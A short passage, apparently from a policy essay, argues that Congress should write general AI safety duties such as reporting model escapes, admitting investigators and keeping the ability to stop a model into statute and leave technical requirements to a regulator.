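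Congress could put the general duties in the statute, such as reporting escapes, admitting investigators and keeping the ability to stop a model, and leave the technical requirements to a regulator. The regulator could then correct a mistake without another vote, but a hostile administration could weaken the requirements just as easily. That is probably the better risk for AI, because a technical rule written for the models of 2026 could be obsolete before companies had to comply with it.
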